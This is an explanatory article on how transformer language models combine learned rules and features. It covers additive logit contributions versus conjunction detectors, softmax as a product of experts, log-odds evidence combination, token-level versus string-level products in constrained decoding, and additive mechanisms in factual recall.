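# How transformers combine several learned rules or features, and how they represent conjunctions

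## Features, rules and the two places a transformer can combine them

A transformer is a neural network that takes a sequence of text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of it. Nearly all large language models are transformers. Training sets their internal numbers, so nobody writes down the rules a model uses to pick its next word. Mechanistic interpretability tries to recover those rules from the trained network. Part of that work studies how transformers combine several rules or features. The next word often has to meet several requirements at once, and some responses are right only when two things are present together. A transformer can handle this in two broad ways. Separate parts of the network can each add to the candidate words' scores, or the network can compute an internal signal that is on only when all the conditions hold.

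### From tokens to probabilities

*Summing Up The Facts* (Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda, 2023) uses the prompt "The Colosseum is in the country of" to study how models recall facts. A tokenizer first splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. That vocabulary had about 50,000 entries in the small models analyzed in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). A lookup table called the embedding then turns each token into a vector, a list that may contain hundreds of numbers in a small model and tens of thousands in a large one.

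From then on the network carries one such vector at every token position. This running vector is the residual stream, and layers change it only by adding to it. If e is the embedding at the last position and c₁, …, cₙ are the vectors that the model's components add there, the final stream is

x = e + c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ.

Each layer has two stages. The first is attention, which moves information between positions through several heads running in parallel. At each position, a head assigns weights that sum to one to that position and all earlier ones, uses them to average vectors computed from those positions, and adds a linear transformation of the average to the stream. In the Colosseum prompt, the network makes its prediction at the final "of", so any information it uses from "Colosseum" must reach that position through one or more heads. Elhage and colleagues point out that each head can be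 treated as adding its own output independently. This is exactly equivalent to the usual textbook description of a layer's heads as a single block with one large output matrix, because that matrix can be split into one piece per head.

The second stage, the multilayer perceptron (MLP), works within a single position. It consists of neurons, typically four times as many as the stream has dimensions. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the stream's entries, adds a constant, and passes the result through a nonlinear function. The simplest is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The neuron then adds a fixed output vector to the stream, scaled by the function's output.

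After the last layer, the unembedding matrix, which has one row uₜ for each token t, turns the final vector x into scores called logits, ℓₜ = uₜ · x. Softmax then exponentiates each logit and divides by the total to give the probabilities pₜ = exp(ℓₜ) / Σₛ exp(ℓₛ). Adding the same number to every logit doesn't change the probabilities, because the extra factor cancels. *Mechanistic Interpretability in the Presence of Architectural Obfuscation* (2025) explains that only differences between logits matter for this reason, and that the difference between the logits of "Italy" and "Spain" equals the difference between the logarithms of their probabilities.

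### Features, superposition, rules and circuits

A feature is a property of the input that the network tracks, such as "this text is in French" or "the subject is the Colosseum". The word is hard to define more precisely. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) weigh three working definitions and say they are not attached even to the one they prefer. In the picture most researchers share of how a network stores features, each feature has a direction in the space of activations (the network's internal vectors), and the activation vector includes a multiple of that direction when the feature is present. For features that are either on or off, Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, write the activation vector as Σₖ fₖ φₖ, where fₖ is 1 or 0 and φₖ is the direction of feature k.

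A feature often does not have a neuron to itself. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) reviews evidence that single neurons, and attention heads too, respond to several unrelated things. One proposed explanation is superposition, which means that a network stores more features than it has dimensions. A space of d dimensions has room for only d mutually perpendicular directions but for many more that are nearly perpendicular. Using nearly perpendicular directions causes interference, since measuring the vector along one feature's direction also picks up a little of the others. Elhage, Hume and colleagues trained a small network to represent five features in two dimensions. It kept only the two most important features when all five were usually active, but kept more than two, with overlapping directions, when the features were rare.

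*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) counts overlapping features as a useful code only if a decoder of a stated type can recover each feature to a stated accuracy. Its smallest example puts two rare features in one dimension. A ReLU decoder recovers both almost perfectly as they become rarer, while every linear decoder leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained. The first feature can be stored as a positive number, for example, and the second as a negative one. This arrangement can lose the conjunction of the two features, because they cancel when present with equal strength, and the decoder then detects neither.

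A rule here is a learned dependence of the form "if these conditions hold, raise or lower these outputs". In *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) give the example "[Canadian city] … speaks → English", in which a Canadian city earlier in the text, followed by "speaks", raises the score of "English". They also describe absence rules, under which "[Montreal] … speaks" lowers that score. A text about Montreal triggers both rules, and the net effect depends on how strongly each contributes. In GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019, they found that around 100 rules of the first type gave a good description of most of the attention features they examined, though the fit was worse in later layers.

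A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that carries out a given task. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026), a review, describes the aim of circuit analysis as finding the smallest such subset. One circuit may implement many rules, and a rule may need several components.

### Direct logit attribution

The additive stream gives researchers a simple way to ask what one component does to the output. Put the sum for x into the formula for the logits and it splits into separate terms:

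ℓₜ = uₜ · e + uₜ · c₁ + … + uₜ · cₙ.

Each term is one component's contribution to the score of token t. Calculating these terms is called direct logit attribution. To measure how much a head raises the score of "Italy" relative to "Spain" in the Colosseum prompt, one multiplies the vector the head adds at "of" by the row for "Italy" and subtracts its product with the row for "Spain". Because a head's output is a weighted sum over earlier positions, Chughtai and colleagues also split its contribution into the part from "Colosseum" and the part from "country".

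The formula leaves out the normalisation just before the unembedding, where the model divides the stream by a measure of the stream's size. That size depends on every component at once, so the map from stream to logits is only nearly linear. Researchers usually treat the divisor as a constant, fixed at its value for the given input. This works well for adding up the components' contributions. In an example from *Sparse Readout Prism* (2026), the contributions sum to within 0.04 of the exact margin of 4.31 logits.

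Direct attribution works less well for predicting the effect of removing a component, because the removal also changes the divisor. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) compared each GPT-2 Small attention head's attribution with the change in the correct token's logit when they subtracted the head's output from the final stream. Over 1,000 stretches of text, the two differed on average by 49% of the typical size of the change. After they briefly retrained the model to divide by fixed constants instead, the discrepancy fell to zero. It was 58% in a control model that had the same amount of retraining but kept its normalisation, so retraining alone did not remove it. For the newer Qwen3, Gemma-3 and OLMo-3 models, *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) reports that the final normalisation acts close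 to a plain rescaling, but still treats direct attribution as an approximation.

The method has two other limits. The contributions add up in logits, not in probabilities, because softmax is nonlinear, as *IG-Lens* (2026) stresses. The method also counts only direct effects, so if an early head activates a neuron many layers later, the neuron's contribution is attributed to the neuron alone.

### Two ways to reach "Italy"

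The answer to the Colosseum prompt must be a country, and it must be where the Colosseum is. "Rome" meets only the second requirement, and "Spain" meets only the first.

Suppose one group of components responds to "Colosseum" and adds 2 to the logits of "Italy" and "Rome", and another responds to "country" and adds 2 to the logits of "Italy", "Spain" and every other country. "Italy" then gets 4, "Rome" and "Spain" get 2 each, and an irrelevant word such as "piano" gets 0. The right answer, "Italy", has the highest logit even though no component represents the combination of "Colosseum" and "country". Chughtai and colleagues found that the models they studied mostly work in this additive way on such prompts.

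The alternative is a conjunction detector. For example, a neuron at the final position could take input from two directions in the residual stream, one for "the subject is the Colosseum" and one for "the question asks for a country". It stays at zero unless both are present, and when active it raises the logit for "Italy" but not for "Rome" or "Spain".

Both solutions end in a sum, because the detector's output is added to the residual stream like any other component's, but the terms of the sum depend on different things. If the prompt contains "city" instead of "country", the Colosseum components in the additive model still add 2 to the "Italy" logit, but in the other model the detector's whole contribution disappears. Direct logit attribution on the original prompt alone cannot distinguish the two models, because in both it finds components that raise the "Italy" logit.

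A researcher who searches an additive model for a "Colosseum and country" unit will find nothing, and may wrongly conclude that the model never combines the two facts. Deleting a component to suppress an answer may remove only part of that answer's score in an additive model, but could remove nearly all of it in a model with a detector.

### The smallest case

Let a be 1 if the prompt names the Colosseum and 0 otherwise, and let b be 1 if the prompt asks for a country and 0 otherwise. There are four possible inputs (a, b).

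| a | b | a + b | a AND b | ReLU(a + b − 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

A cutoff at 1.5 separates the last row of the a + b column from the other three, so addition is enough when the model only has to make a decision. This is why the additive solution can work at the output, where one logit only has to be higher than the others.

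As a number, though, a + b is not the same as AND, and no choice of weights will make it so. Any linear function g(a, b) = αa + βb + γ (the constant γ is allowed) satisfies

g(0,0) + g(1,1) = g(0,1) + g(1,0),

because both sides equal α + β + 2γ. For AND the left side is 1 and the right side is 0. The errors on the four inputs have to make up that gap of 1 between them, so at least one must be 1/4 or larger. The function (a + b)/2 − 1/4 achieves this bound and is wrong by exactly 1/4 on every row.

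One ReLU neuron can compute the conjunction of two binary features a and b as ReLU(a + b − 1). Across the four possible inputs, a + b − 1 equals −1, 0, 0 and 1, and ReLU turns the −1 into 0, so the output is 1 only when both features are present. Hänni and colleagues use this identity as the straightforward way to compute conjunctions, with one neuron per pair of features. At that rate, computing every pairwise conjunction of 1,000 features takes 499,500 neurons. The identity also requires inputs of exactly 0 or 1. If features can vary in strength, a = 2 and b = 0 give ReLU(1) = 1, so the neuron responds to one strong feature as if both were present.

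Whether a cutoff is good enough depends on how later layers use the result. Hänni and colleagues distinguish a feature that some cutoff can separate from one whose value a linear function can recover to within a small error ε on every input. The sum a + b represents AND in the first sense, but in the second only if ε is larger than 1/4. Later layers take weighted sums of their inputs, so partial values such as the two 1s in the middle of the a + b column carry over into further computation. Hänni and colleagues also prove that a cutoff can separate each of two features while no cutoff separates their conjunction, even after another MLP layer.

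Trained models can show the effects of a missing conjunction. In the 2021 study, Elhage and colleagues examined networks with one layer of attention and no MLP, and found heads that made "mind" more likely after "keep … in" and "bay" more likely after "keep … at". Such a head must also make "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely. How strongly it attends to "keep" depends on both "keep" and the current word, "in" or "at", but which words it makes more likely depends only on "keep", so it cannot favor "mind" only after "in" and "bay" only after "at". They thought this was probably a good tradeoff for the model overall, and often saw such errors.

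## Adding logits multiplies probabilities

In the additive solution to the Colosseum prompt, "Italy" gets 2 from both groups of components, while "Rome" and "Spain" each get 2 from only one. Because softmax exponentiates the logits, each added 2 multiplies a word's weight by e², or about 7.4. "Italy" therefore has a weight of about 55, "Rome" and "Spain" 7.4 each, and "piano" 1. If these were the only four words in the vocabulary, "Italy" would have a probability of 0.78. With only one of the groups, its probability would be 0.44, the same as that of "Rome" or "Spain", depending on the group.

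### The softmax identity

Let a and b be two lists of logits over the same tokens, and let p = softmax(a) and q = softmax(b) be the probabilities that each list would produce alone. By definition exp(aₜ) = A pₜ, where A is the sum of exp(aₛ) over all tokens s, and likewise exp(bₜ) = B qₜ. Then

softmax(a + b)ₜ = exp(aₜ) exp(bₜ) / Σₛ exp(aₛ) exp(bₛ) = AB pₜqₜ / Σₛ AB pₛqₛ = pₜqₜ / Σₛ pₛqₛ.

The constants A and B cancel, which leaves the product of the two probabilities, rescaled to sum to one. The same argument works for any number of lists. An example with three tokens shows how the result differs from an average:

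| Token | First rule | Second rule | Product | Product, rescaled | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.07 | 0.32 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.12 | 0.55 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.03 | 0.14 | 0.20 |

Averaging the two rules' probabilities leaves tokens 1 and 2 tied, but multiplying them favors token 2. This is because the second rule makes token 2 six times as likely as token 1, while the first makes token 1 only three and a half times as likely as token 2.

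A rule with larger logits has more influence on the result. Multiplying a rule's logits by w raises each of its probabilities to the power w, then rescales them to sum to 1. Doubling the first rule's logits would change its column to 0.49, 0.04 and 0.01 before rescaling, and token 1 would then have the highest combined probability, 0.64.

In a transformer, the terms uₜ · cᵢ from direct logit attribution form one such list for each component. With the final normalisation held fixed, the model's output is the rescaled product of one distribution per component and one for the embedding. The model never computes these separate distributions, and none of them has to be a sensible prediction.

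### Rules as grammars

A grammar, in the formal sense, is a function that accepts or rejects every string. For example, a small grammar for lowercase letters could require that "q" is followed by "u" and that "i" comes before "e" except after "c". Each rule is also a grammar on its own, and the combined grammar accepts a string only if both rules do. Both accept "abc" and "quie". The string "ei" breaks only the second rule, "qie" breaks only the first, and "qei" breaks both. The set of strings the combined grammar accepts is the intersection of the sets each rule accepts, so adding a rule can remove strings from this set but never add any.

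A probabilistic version gives each string a weight instead of accepting or rejecting it. Suppose every violation halves the weight. Then "abc" and "quie" have a weight of 1, "ei" and "qie" have 1/2, and "qei" has 1/4. The weights multiply across rules, so their logarithms add, and each violation subtracts log 2, or about 0.69, from the string's log weight.

The same rules can work one letter at a time. After a "q", the first rule subtracts 20 from the logit of every letter except "u". After an "e" that doesn't follow a "c", the second subtracts 20 from the logit of "i". Everywhere else they contribute nothing. Since exp(−20) is about two billionths, a strongly negative logit acts as a veto, and the letter will almost never appear, however probable it is under the other rule. A third component could still overturn the veto by adding 20 or more to the same logit. Averaging probabilities provides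 no veto, because a letter with a probability of zero under one rule keeps half of its probability under the other.

A single component can rule out an answer by giving it a very negative logit, so adding logits is a natural way to impose requirements that must all hold. This also makes the sum fragile, since one overconfident component can rule out the right answer.

### Products of experts

Statisticians were averaging log-probabilities long before neural language models. Hinton (1999), in *Products of Experts*, cites a 1986 review of such "logarithmic opinion pools", in which the weights on the opinions sum to one. Statisticians studying these pools mostly looked for the best weights for existing models. Hinton proposed training the models together so that each could specialize.

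Hinton (2002), in *Training Products of Experts by Minimizing Contrastive Divergence*, defines the combined probability of a data vector d as

p(d) = Πₘ fₘ(d) / Σ_c Πₘ fₘ(c),

where fₘ is the m-th expert and c runs over every possible data vector. An expert here is a fairly simple probability model, though fₘ doesn't have to be a probability as long as it is positive. The examples for language are close to the spelling rules above. One expert could make sure that the tenses in a sentence agree, another that the subject and verb agree in number, and a third could make strings with size adjectives before color adjectives more likely than the reverse.

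The argument for multiplying models' distributions instead of averaging them is that the result can be sharper. Hinton's example is images of faces, which take about 35 numbers to describe (shape, pose, expression, lighting). A mixture, meaning a weighted average of models, can't be sharper than the models in it, and each of those has to be broad for the mixture to cover all 35 dimensions. In a product, each model can constrain just a few dimensions, as long as together they constrain all of them. A model can also waste much of its probability on bad data, provided that the other models waste theirs elsewhere. In the Colosseum example, one group of components likewise puts half of its boost on "Rome", and the other puts most of its boost on the wrong countries.

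The 1999 paper shows when this helps. For a logarithmic opinion pool, the divergence from the true distribution (a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another) is never larger than the weighted average of the experts' own divergences. The improvement is −log Z, where Z is the total before rescaling, and it comes entirely from experts disagreeing about things that don't occur. If the experts are identical, Z is 1 and there is no improvement.

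Hinton discusses the restricted Boltzmann machine, a network with one visible and one hidden layer, which resembles a layer of neurons. Each hidden unit is an expert. It makes every visible unit equally likely to be on or off when it is off, and its weights set the log-odds of each visible unit when it is on. A ReLU neuron whose output vector raises the logits of certain tokens behaves similarly, since it adds nothing when its activation is zero and a fixed pattern of logits when it is active.

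Hinton's denominator, however, sums over all possible data vectors, which for sequential data means all possible sequences. That sum is so hard to compute that Hinton needed a special training method. A transformer's softmax sums only over the vocabulary, separately at each token. This makes the normalized product much easier to compute, but it gives a different distribution over texts than normalizing once over whole sequences would.

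### Constraints, evidence and conjunctions

"Both rules hold", "both sources agree" and "both events happen" sound alike, and all three involve multiplying probabilities. They have different answers.

In the cases so far, two rules each assign probabilities to the candidates for a single token position, and the rescaled product of those probabilities favors candidates that do well under both rules.

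The same arithmetic applies to evidence about one proposition, where the only two candidates are true and false. Suppose two independent sources each put the probability of rain tomorrow at 0.9, and the probability was 0.5 beforehand. Each source gives odds of 9 to 1. Combining them multiplies the odds to 81 to 1, which is a probability of 81/82, or about 0.988, higher than either source gave alone.

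The conjunction of two propositions is a different question. If rain in Paris and rain in Tokyo are independent and each has a probability of 0.9, the probability of rain in both is 0.81, which is lower than each city's own probability.

Both answers begin with 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, but only one is then rescaled. Suppose two biased coins each land heads with probability 0.9. When we toss them together, both land heads 81% of the time and both land tails 1% of the time. If we discard every toss in which they differ, the share of heads among the rest is 0.81/0.82, or 0.988. Combining evidence works the same way because the two sources describe the same fact, so we discard outcomes in which one is right and the other is wrong. Hinton describes products of experts in the same way, with every expert repeatedly generating data independently until they all happen to produce the same thing.

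We can combine evidence by adding its contributions to the log-odds. *Transformers are Bayesian Networks* (Coppola, 2026) traces this method to Alan Turing and I. J. Good, who used it to break Enigma ciphers in the Second World War. They defined the weight of a piece of evidence as the change it makes to the log-odds of a hypothesis. The table compares the result of adding log-odds, assuming even prior odds, with the true AND and OR probabilities for two independent events.

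| Inputs | Add log-odds | AND | OR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.9 | 0.988 | 0.81 | 0.99 |
| 0.1, 0.1 | 0.012 | 0.01 | 0.19 |
| 0.8, 0.4 | 0.727 | 0.32 | 0.88 |
| 0.9, 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.09 | 0.91 |

The sum is almost the same as OR in the first row and AND in the second. In *Logical Activation Functions*, Lowe, Earle and colleagues (2021) used this fact to build replacements for ReLU. They derived the exact AND and OR of two independent log-odds, x and y, and then approximated them with functions that are easier to compute. Their approximate AND is x + y when both are negative and the smaller of the two otherwise. Their approximate OR is x + y when both are positive and the larger otherwise.

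Adding logits multiplies odds, which can approximate either AND or OR. When an event is unlikely, its odds p/(1 − p) are close to p, so multiplying two small odds nearly multiplies the probabilities, which is AND. When two events are very likely, the odds against them are small, and multiplying those gives roughly the probability that neither happens. Subtracting that from one gives the probability that at least one happens, which is OR.

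This is partly why a paper about vetoing unlikely tokens describes the sum as AND, while one about accumulating strong evidence may describe the same sum as OR. The label also depends on the cutoff. Lowe and colleagues point out that when each input is 0 or 1, lowering the cutoff on the sum from 1.5 to 0.5 turns AND into OR.

Coppola proves that a transformer with sigmoid neurons (which convert log-odds into probabilities) carries out a form of belief propagation, an algorithm for updating linked probabilities. The paper uses both labels within one layer. Attention is labeled "AND" because it brings all the required inputs to one place before the MLP runs. The MLP's sum of log-odds is labeled "OR", and the product m₀m₁ inside the formula is a further "AND". So "AND" in this paper can mean that two inputs are available together, not that both are true.

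In the paper's example, Jack likes Jill with probability 0.8, Jill likes Jack with probability 0.4, and the network updates the probability that they will date. Adding the log-odds gives 0.727. This is correct if the two attractions are independent evidence for a date and the prior odds are even. But if a date requires both attractions and they are independent, its probability is at most 0.32. Coppola also notes that addition has no equivalent of the rule that one false input makes a conjunction false. Equal and opposite evidence cancels to give 0.5, as in the last row of the table.

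### The prior correction and double-counting

The rain example assumed even prior odds. In general, two predictions of the same thing both contain its base rate, and the product counts it twice. For a next token t and two pieces of context a and b, the right formula follows from Bayes' rule if a and b are independent once t is known:

p(t | a, b) ∝ p(t) p(a | t) p(b | t).

Bayes' rule also gives p(a | t) = p(t | a) p(a) / p(t), and the same for b. Substituting both, and dropping p(a) and p(b) because they don't depend on t, leaves

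p(t | a, b) ∝ p(t | a) p(t | b) / p(t).

In logarithms, one adds the two predictions and subtracts the base rate once. With n sources one subtracts it n − 1 times.

The correction can be large. Suppose an event has a base rate of 0.1 and each of two sources raises it to 0.5. The raw product stays at 0.5. But each source multiplied the odds by 9, from 1:9 to 1:1, so together they should move the odds to 9:1, a probability of 0.9. If the base rate is instead 0.9 and both sources give 0.9, neither has added any information, so the right answer is 0.9, but the raw product gives 0.988.

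Language researchers have used the formula for decades. In 1995, *Tagging the Teleman Corpus* applied it to the rules of a grammar that assigns parts of speech. It treated each type of context as a separate source and multiplied the ratios P(T | Sᵢ)/P(T), where T is the tag. *Naive Bayes-based Context Extension for Large Language Models* (2024) uses the version for n sources to combine a language model's predictions from several contexts, so that the model can use more text than fits in one. It notes that the independence assumption can limit the method in practice, and replaces the formula with (β + 1) times a pooled log-prediction minus β times the log of the base rate, where β is adjustable. This equals the original formula when the pooled log-prediction is the average of the individual log-predictions and β is n − 1.

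Correlated sources cause a second kind of double-counting, which subtracting the base rate doesn't fix. If the second source merely copied the first, two reports of 0.9 still justify only 0.9, but with even prior odds the formula gives 0.988, and a third identical report would raise it to 0.9986. *Learning to Model and Ignore Dataset Bias with Mixed Capacity Ensembles* (2020) describes how, in general, information that two models share gets "over-used" when their predictions are multiplied. The paper uses this effect by training a simple and a complex model through the corrected product, so that the penalty for overlap pushes them to learn different things.

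Components that train together can adjust to each other. Two identical components can each supply half of the right log-odds, so their sum is correct. The sum can go wrong when one of them is missing or when the correlation changes. *Don't Take the Easy Way Out* (Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer, 2019) contains a clear example, from an attempt to stop models from relying on superficial cues. The researchers first trained a small model on the cue alone. Then they trained a main model through the product of the two, softmax(log p + log b), where p is the main model's prediction and b is the small model's, hoping the main model would learn everything except the cue. At test time they used the main model by itself.

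Clark and colleagues trained models to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They added a token that usually indicated the correct answer. In one version of the data, they also added a marker that showed when the token was random. This broke the independence assumption, because the main model could use the marker to detect when the small model was unreliable. The main model learned to subtract the small model's contribution in those cases. When the main model was used alone on marked examples, it gave the answer the token indicated a probability of only 22.5%, instead of the correct 33%. They then let the main model scale the small model's logits by a learned factor g(x). The factor fell to about 0 where the token was random and was about 1.9 elsewhere, and the probability rose to 34.5%.

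The same thing could happen inside a transformer, whose components all train together. A component with odd-looking logits may be correcting another component, so its distribution in isolation can be misleading about the rule it implements.

### When either rule is enough

Some rules are alternatives, such as the rules of French and English, since a sentence can be good French or good English but is hardly ever both. Multiplying a French model's probabilities by an English model's leaves only the few strings that are acceptable in both languages. The usual way to represent "or" is to average the probabilities, which is equivalent to choosing a language at random and then following its grammar. In general, this average can't be written as a sum of logits, because the logarithm of a sum doesn't split into separate terms.

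Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo*, treat averaging and multiplying probabilities as cases of the generalized mean (Σₖ wₖ pₖ^τ)^(1/τ), rescaled to sum to one. At τ = 1 this is the weighted average, and as τ approaches 0 it becomes the weighted product. When τ is 0 or less, a string gets zero probability if any model gives it zero. When τ is above 0, a string gets nonzero probability if any model gives it nonzero probability. Before rescaling, the mean approaches the minimum of the models' probabilities as τ goes to −∞ and the maximum as τ goes to +∞.

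They compared four members of the family (minimum, product, average and maximum) by combining pairs of prompts or pairs of models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. The five tasks included database queries, school mathematics and word sorting. Combinations that favor consensus did better than averages, and the minimum did best overall. Combining helped little on multiple-choice questions. Arithmetic partly explains the result. The expected accuracy of an average is the average of the models' accuracies, so it can't exceed that of the better model, whereas a product can when the models make different mistakes but share the right answer.

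In one special case, a sum of logits does produce an OR. Suppose a Russian grammar uses only Cyrillic characters, an English grammar uses only Latin ones, and each assigns a fixed tiny value ε = 10⁻²⁰ to any string with characters outside its alphabet. If r(s) and e(s) are the grammars' ordinary probabilities, the product is ε r(s) for a Russian string, ε e(s) for an English one and ε² for a string that mixes the two. Rescaling removes one factor of ε from everything and leaves an even mixture of Russian and English, with mixed strings still practically excluded. In logits, every Russian or English string gets one penalty of about −46, which cancels because it is the same for all of them, and a mixed string gets two.

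This is sensitive to the sizes of the penalties and to any overlap between the grammars. If one grammar's penalty were −40 instead of −46, the other language would become about 400 times as likely. If both grammars accepted a string of digits such as "1945", that string would receive no penalty and would take nearly all the probability.

A large model has a good reason to use a switch instead of adding alternatives directly. The switch is an internal feature that represents the language of the text and changes what later layers do. The French and English parts of the model can then share everything that doesn't depend on language, such as arithmetic. In small networks, adding alternatives directly may be easier to learn. For instance, networks trained on modular addition sum several partial circuits that are each often wrong, much like a vote. A lookup table is the extreme case of the OR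 approach, since it accepts a string that matches any memorized case.

### Tokens and whole strings

Even when every rule must hold, multiplying probabilities token by token can give a different result from multiplying them over whole strings. Suppose rule 1 allows only the strings "ax" and "by", with equal probability, and rule 2 allows only "ay" and "by", also with equal probability. Over whole strings, the product leaves only "by". Token by token, both rules give "a" and "b" half the probability at the first position, so the rescaled product does too, and the model picks "a" half the time. Rule 1 then requires "x" and rule 2 requires "y", so every token has a product of zero and there is nothing left to rescale. If the vetoes were finite, disallowed tokens would keep some probability, and the model would pick a token that breaks at least one of the rules.

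The rescaling causes the mismatch. At each step the token-level method divides by Lₜ = Σₛ pₛqₛ, which measures how much the two rules agree. A string's probability under this method is therefore its string-level weight divided by the product of all the Lₜ. Where the rules conflict, Lₜ is small, so dividing by it offsets the low weight that the conflict produced. In the example, L is 1 after "b" and 0 after "a", but the method chooses between "a" and "b" before computing either value.

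Loula, LeBrun and colleagues (2025), in *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo*, call the two versions the global and the local product of experts. They study the case where one factor is a language model and the others score how well a text meets some constraint, such as being valid code. The local version would be exact if each unfinished text's score were the expected final score over all the ways the model might complete it. Because computing that expectation is generally infeasible, they keep many partial texts, weight each by the factors Lₜ that the local method drops, and repeatedly copy the promising ones and discard the rest. On four tasks, including Python code and molecule design, small open models using this method outperformed models more than eight times their size.

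Blocking only illegal tokens at each step can lead to dead ends, and it also biases which valid strings the model writes. Suppose a model begins half of its strings with "a" and half with "b", and a constraint rules out 90% of what would follow "a" and nothing after "b". A method that only blocks illegal tokens still begins with "a" half the time, but among the model's strings that satisfy the constraint, the share beginning with "a" is 0.05/0.55, or one in eleven. *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* (Dang, Song and colleagues, 2026) reports that the widely used tools for making a model write in a given format work in this local way. Such a tool may let a model open bracket after bracket, each one legal, until it runs out of space to close them. Blocking every token that can't lead to a valid ending in the space left removes the dead ends but not the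 bias. To reduce the bias, Dang and colleagues also estimate how likely a valid ending is, with a simpler model trained to imitate the language model. *Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling* (2025) uses the total probability of the legal tokens at each step, which the local method computes anyway, to detect when a text is heading for a dead end.

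The distortion also appears with ordinary prompts. Chan and colleagues gave GPT-2 the prompts "My favorite physicist is" and "My favorite author is" and searched for 200 completions that scored well under the token-level product. The token-level product overrated "a great guy." and underrated "Carl Sagan.", because "a" is a likely next word after both prompts even though few good answers to both begin with it. They then scored the completions under a single prompt that asked for a favorite "physicist and author". These scores had a correlation of 0.958 with the string-level product and 0.090 with the token-level product, the latter statistically indistinguishable from zero. The test covered only one pair of prompts on a small, old model.

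A trained transformer can avoid these traps, since training on complete texts rewards predicting the true probability of each next token, which depends on what can follow. But it can't always do so by adding up rules. Suppose that some contexts call for rule 1, some for rule 2, some for both and some for neither. At the first position, the logit of "b" minus the logit of "a" should be large when both rules apply and zero otherwise, since neither rule alone makes one letter more likely than the other. This is the AND pattern from the four-row table of the smallest case, which no sum of separate terms could reproduce, so the transformer needs a component that responds to the two rules together.

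## How subject and relation are added together in factual recall

The Colosseum prompt is an example of factual recall, in which a prompt names a subject (the Colosseum) and a relation (being in a country), and the model supplies the missing attribute ("Italy"). Chughtai and colleagues reported in February 2024 that models do this mostly by addition. They worked mainly with Pythia-2.8b, an open research model with 2.8 billion parameters, and ran shorter checks on GPT2-XL, GPT-J and Pythia-6.9b. All four models are now old, and research on newer ones has confirmed parts of the argument and revised others.

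They wrote 106 prompts by hand for 10 relations, including countries, capitals, sports and universities. Each prompt needed one clear answer, so they avoided prompts such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", which both "Paris" and "France" complete correctly. For each prompt, they also listed two sets of attributes, S for facts about the subject and R for possible answers to the relation. For "Kobe Bryant plays the sport of", S includes "NBA", "Lakers" and "USA", R includes "tennis", "golf" and "football", and both include the correct answer, "basketball".

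A model's output is additive, in their definition, if it meets three conditions:

1. Several components independently and directly raise the correct attribute's logit, relative to the average logit over the vocabulary.
2. The components differ in kind, meaning that they favor noticeably different sets of tokens.
3. Their contributions reinforce each other on the correct attribute, even if some components would rank another token first on their own.

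The second condition excludes a model that just adds two copies of the same component. Their toy model tests whether a number is divisible by 6. It adds 1 if the number is even and 1 if it is a multiple of 3, then checks whether the total exceeds 1.5, as in the smallest case of a + b.

### An invented example

Suppose that the components responding to "Colosseum" and those responding to "country" produce the following logits. The numbers are invented.

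| Token | Subject scores | Relation scores | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rome | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Italy | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Spain | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| piano | 0 | 0 | 0 |

"Rome" has the highest subject score and "Spain" has the highest relation score, but "Italy" has the highest sum. If these were the only four words, "Italy" would have a probability of 0.25 under either set of scores alone and 0.57 under the sum.

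Researchers often measure the logit of the right answer minus that of one wrong answer, which can hide half of the mechanism. With the same numbers as above, if the wrong answer is "Spain", the subject scores contribute +2 and the relation scores −1, so the relation components look harmful. If the wrong answer is "Rome", the signs are reversed. Chughtai and colleagues criticize earlier circuit research for this reason. In one well-known task, a model completes "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for", and the researchers measured the logit of "Mary" minus that of "John". Since both are names, this difference doesn't capture whatever made the model expect a name.

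### Subject heads, relation heads, mixed heads and MLPs

To sort attention heads into types, they split each head's direct logit attribution by source token. If αₖ is the head's attention weight on position k and vₖ is the vector it would add if it attended only to that position, its contribution to the logit of token t is

Σₖ αₖ (uₜ · vₖ).

The terms for the subject's positions and the terms for the relation's positions can then be added up separately. They averaged each total for the correct attribute over all prompts with the same relation. A head is a subject head if its average subject total is more than ten times its average relation total, a relation head if its average relation total is more than ten times its average subject total, and a mixed head otherwise. They acknowledge that the cutoff is somewhat arbitrary. The fourth mechanism is the MLPs at the final position.

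| Mechanism | What it mainly raises | Share of the top ten heads | Share of the correct logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject heads | Facts about the subject (S) | 37% | 18% |
| Relation heads | Possible answers (R) | 33% | 24% |
| Mixed heads | Both, favoring the correct answer | 30% | 27% |
| MLPs | Possible answers (R) | – | 30% |

The shares of the logit leave out several components that lowered it.

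Subject heads read from the last token of the subject, where early MLPs have gathered many facts about it. Each head specializes in a category of facts, though the categories aren't always neat. For example, one head outputs "basketball" for Michael Jordan and "tennis" for Roger Federer, but "fight" for the Colosseum. Another head outputs "Italy", "Rome" and "Roman" for the Colosseum.

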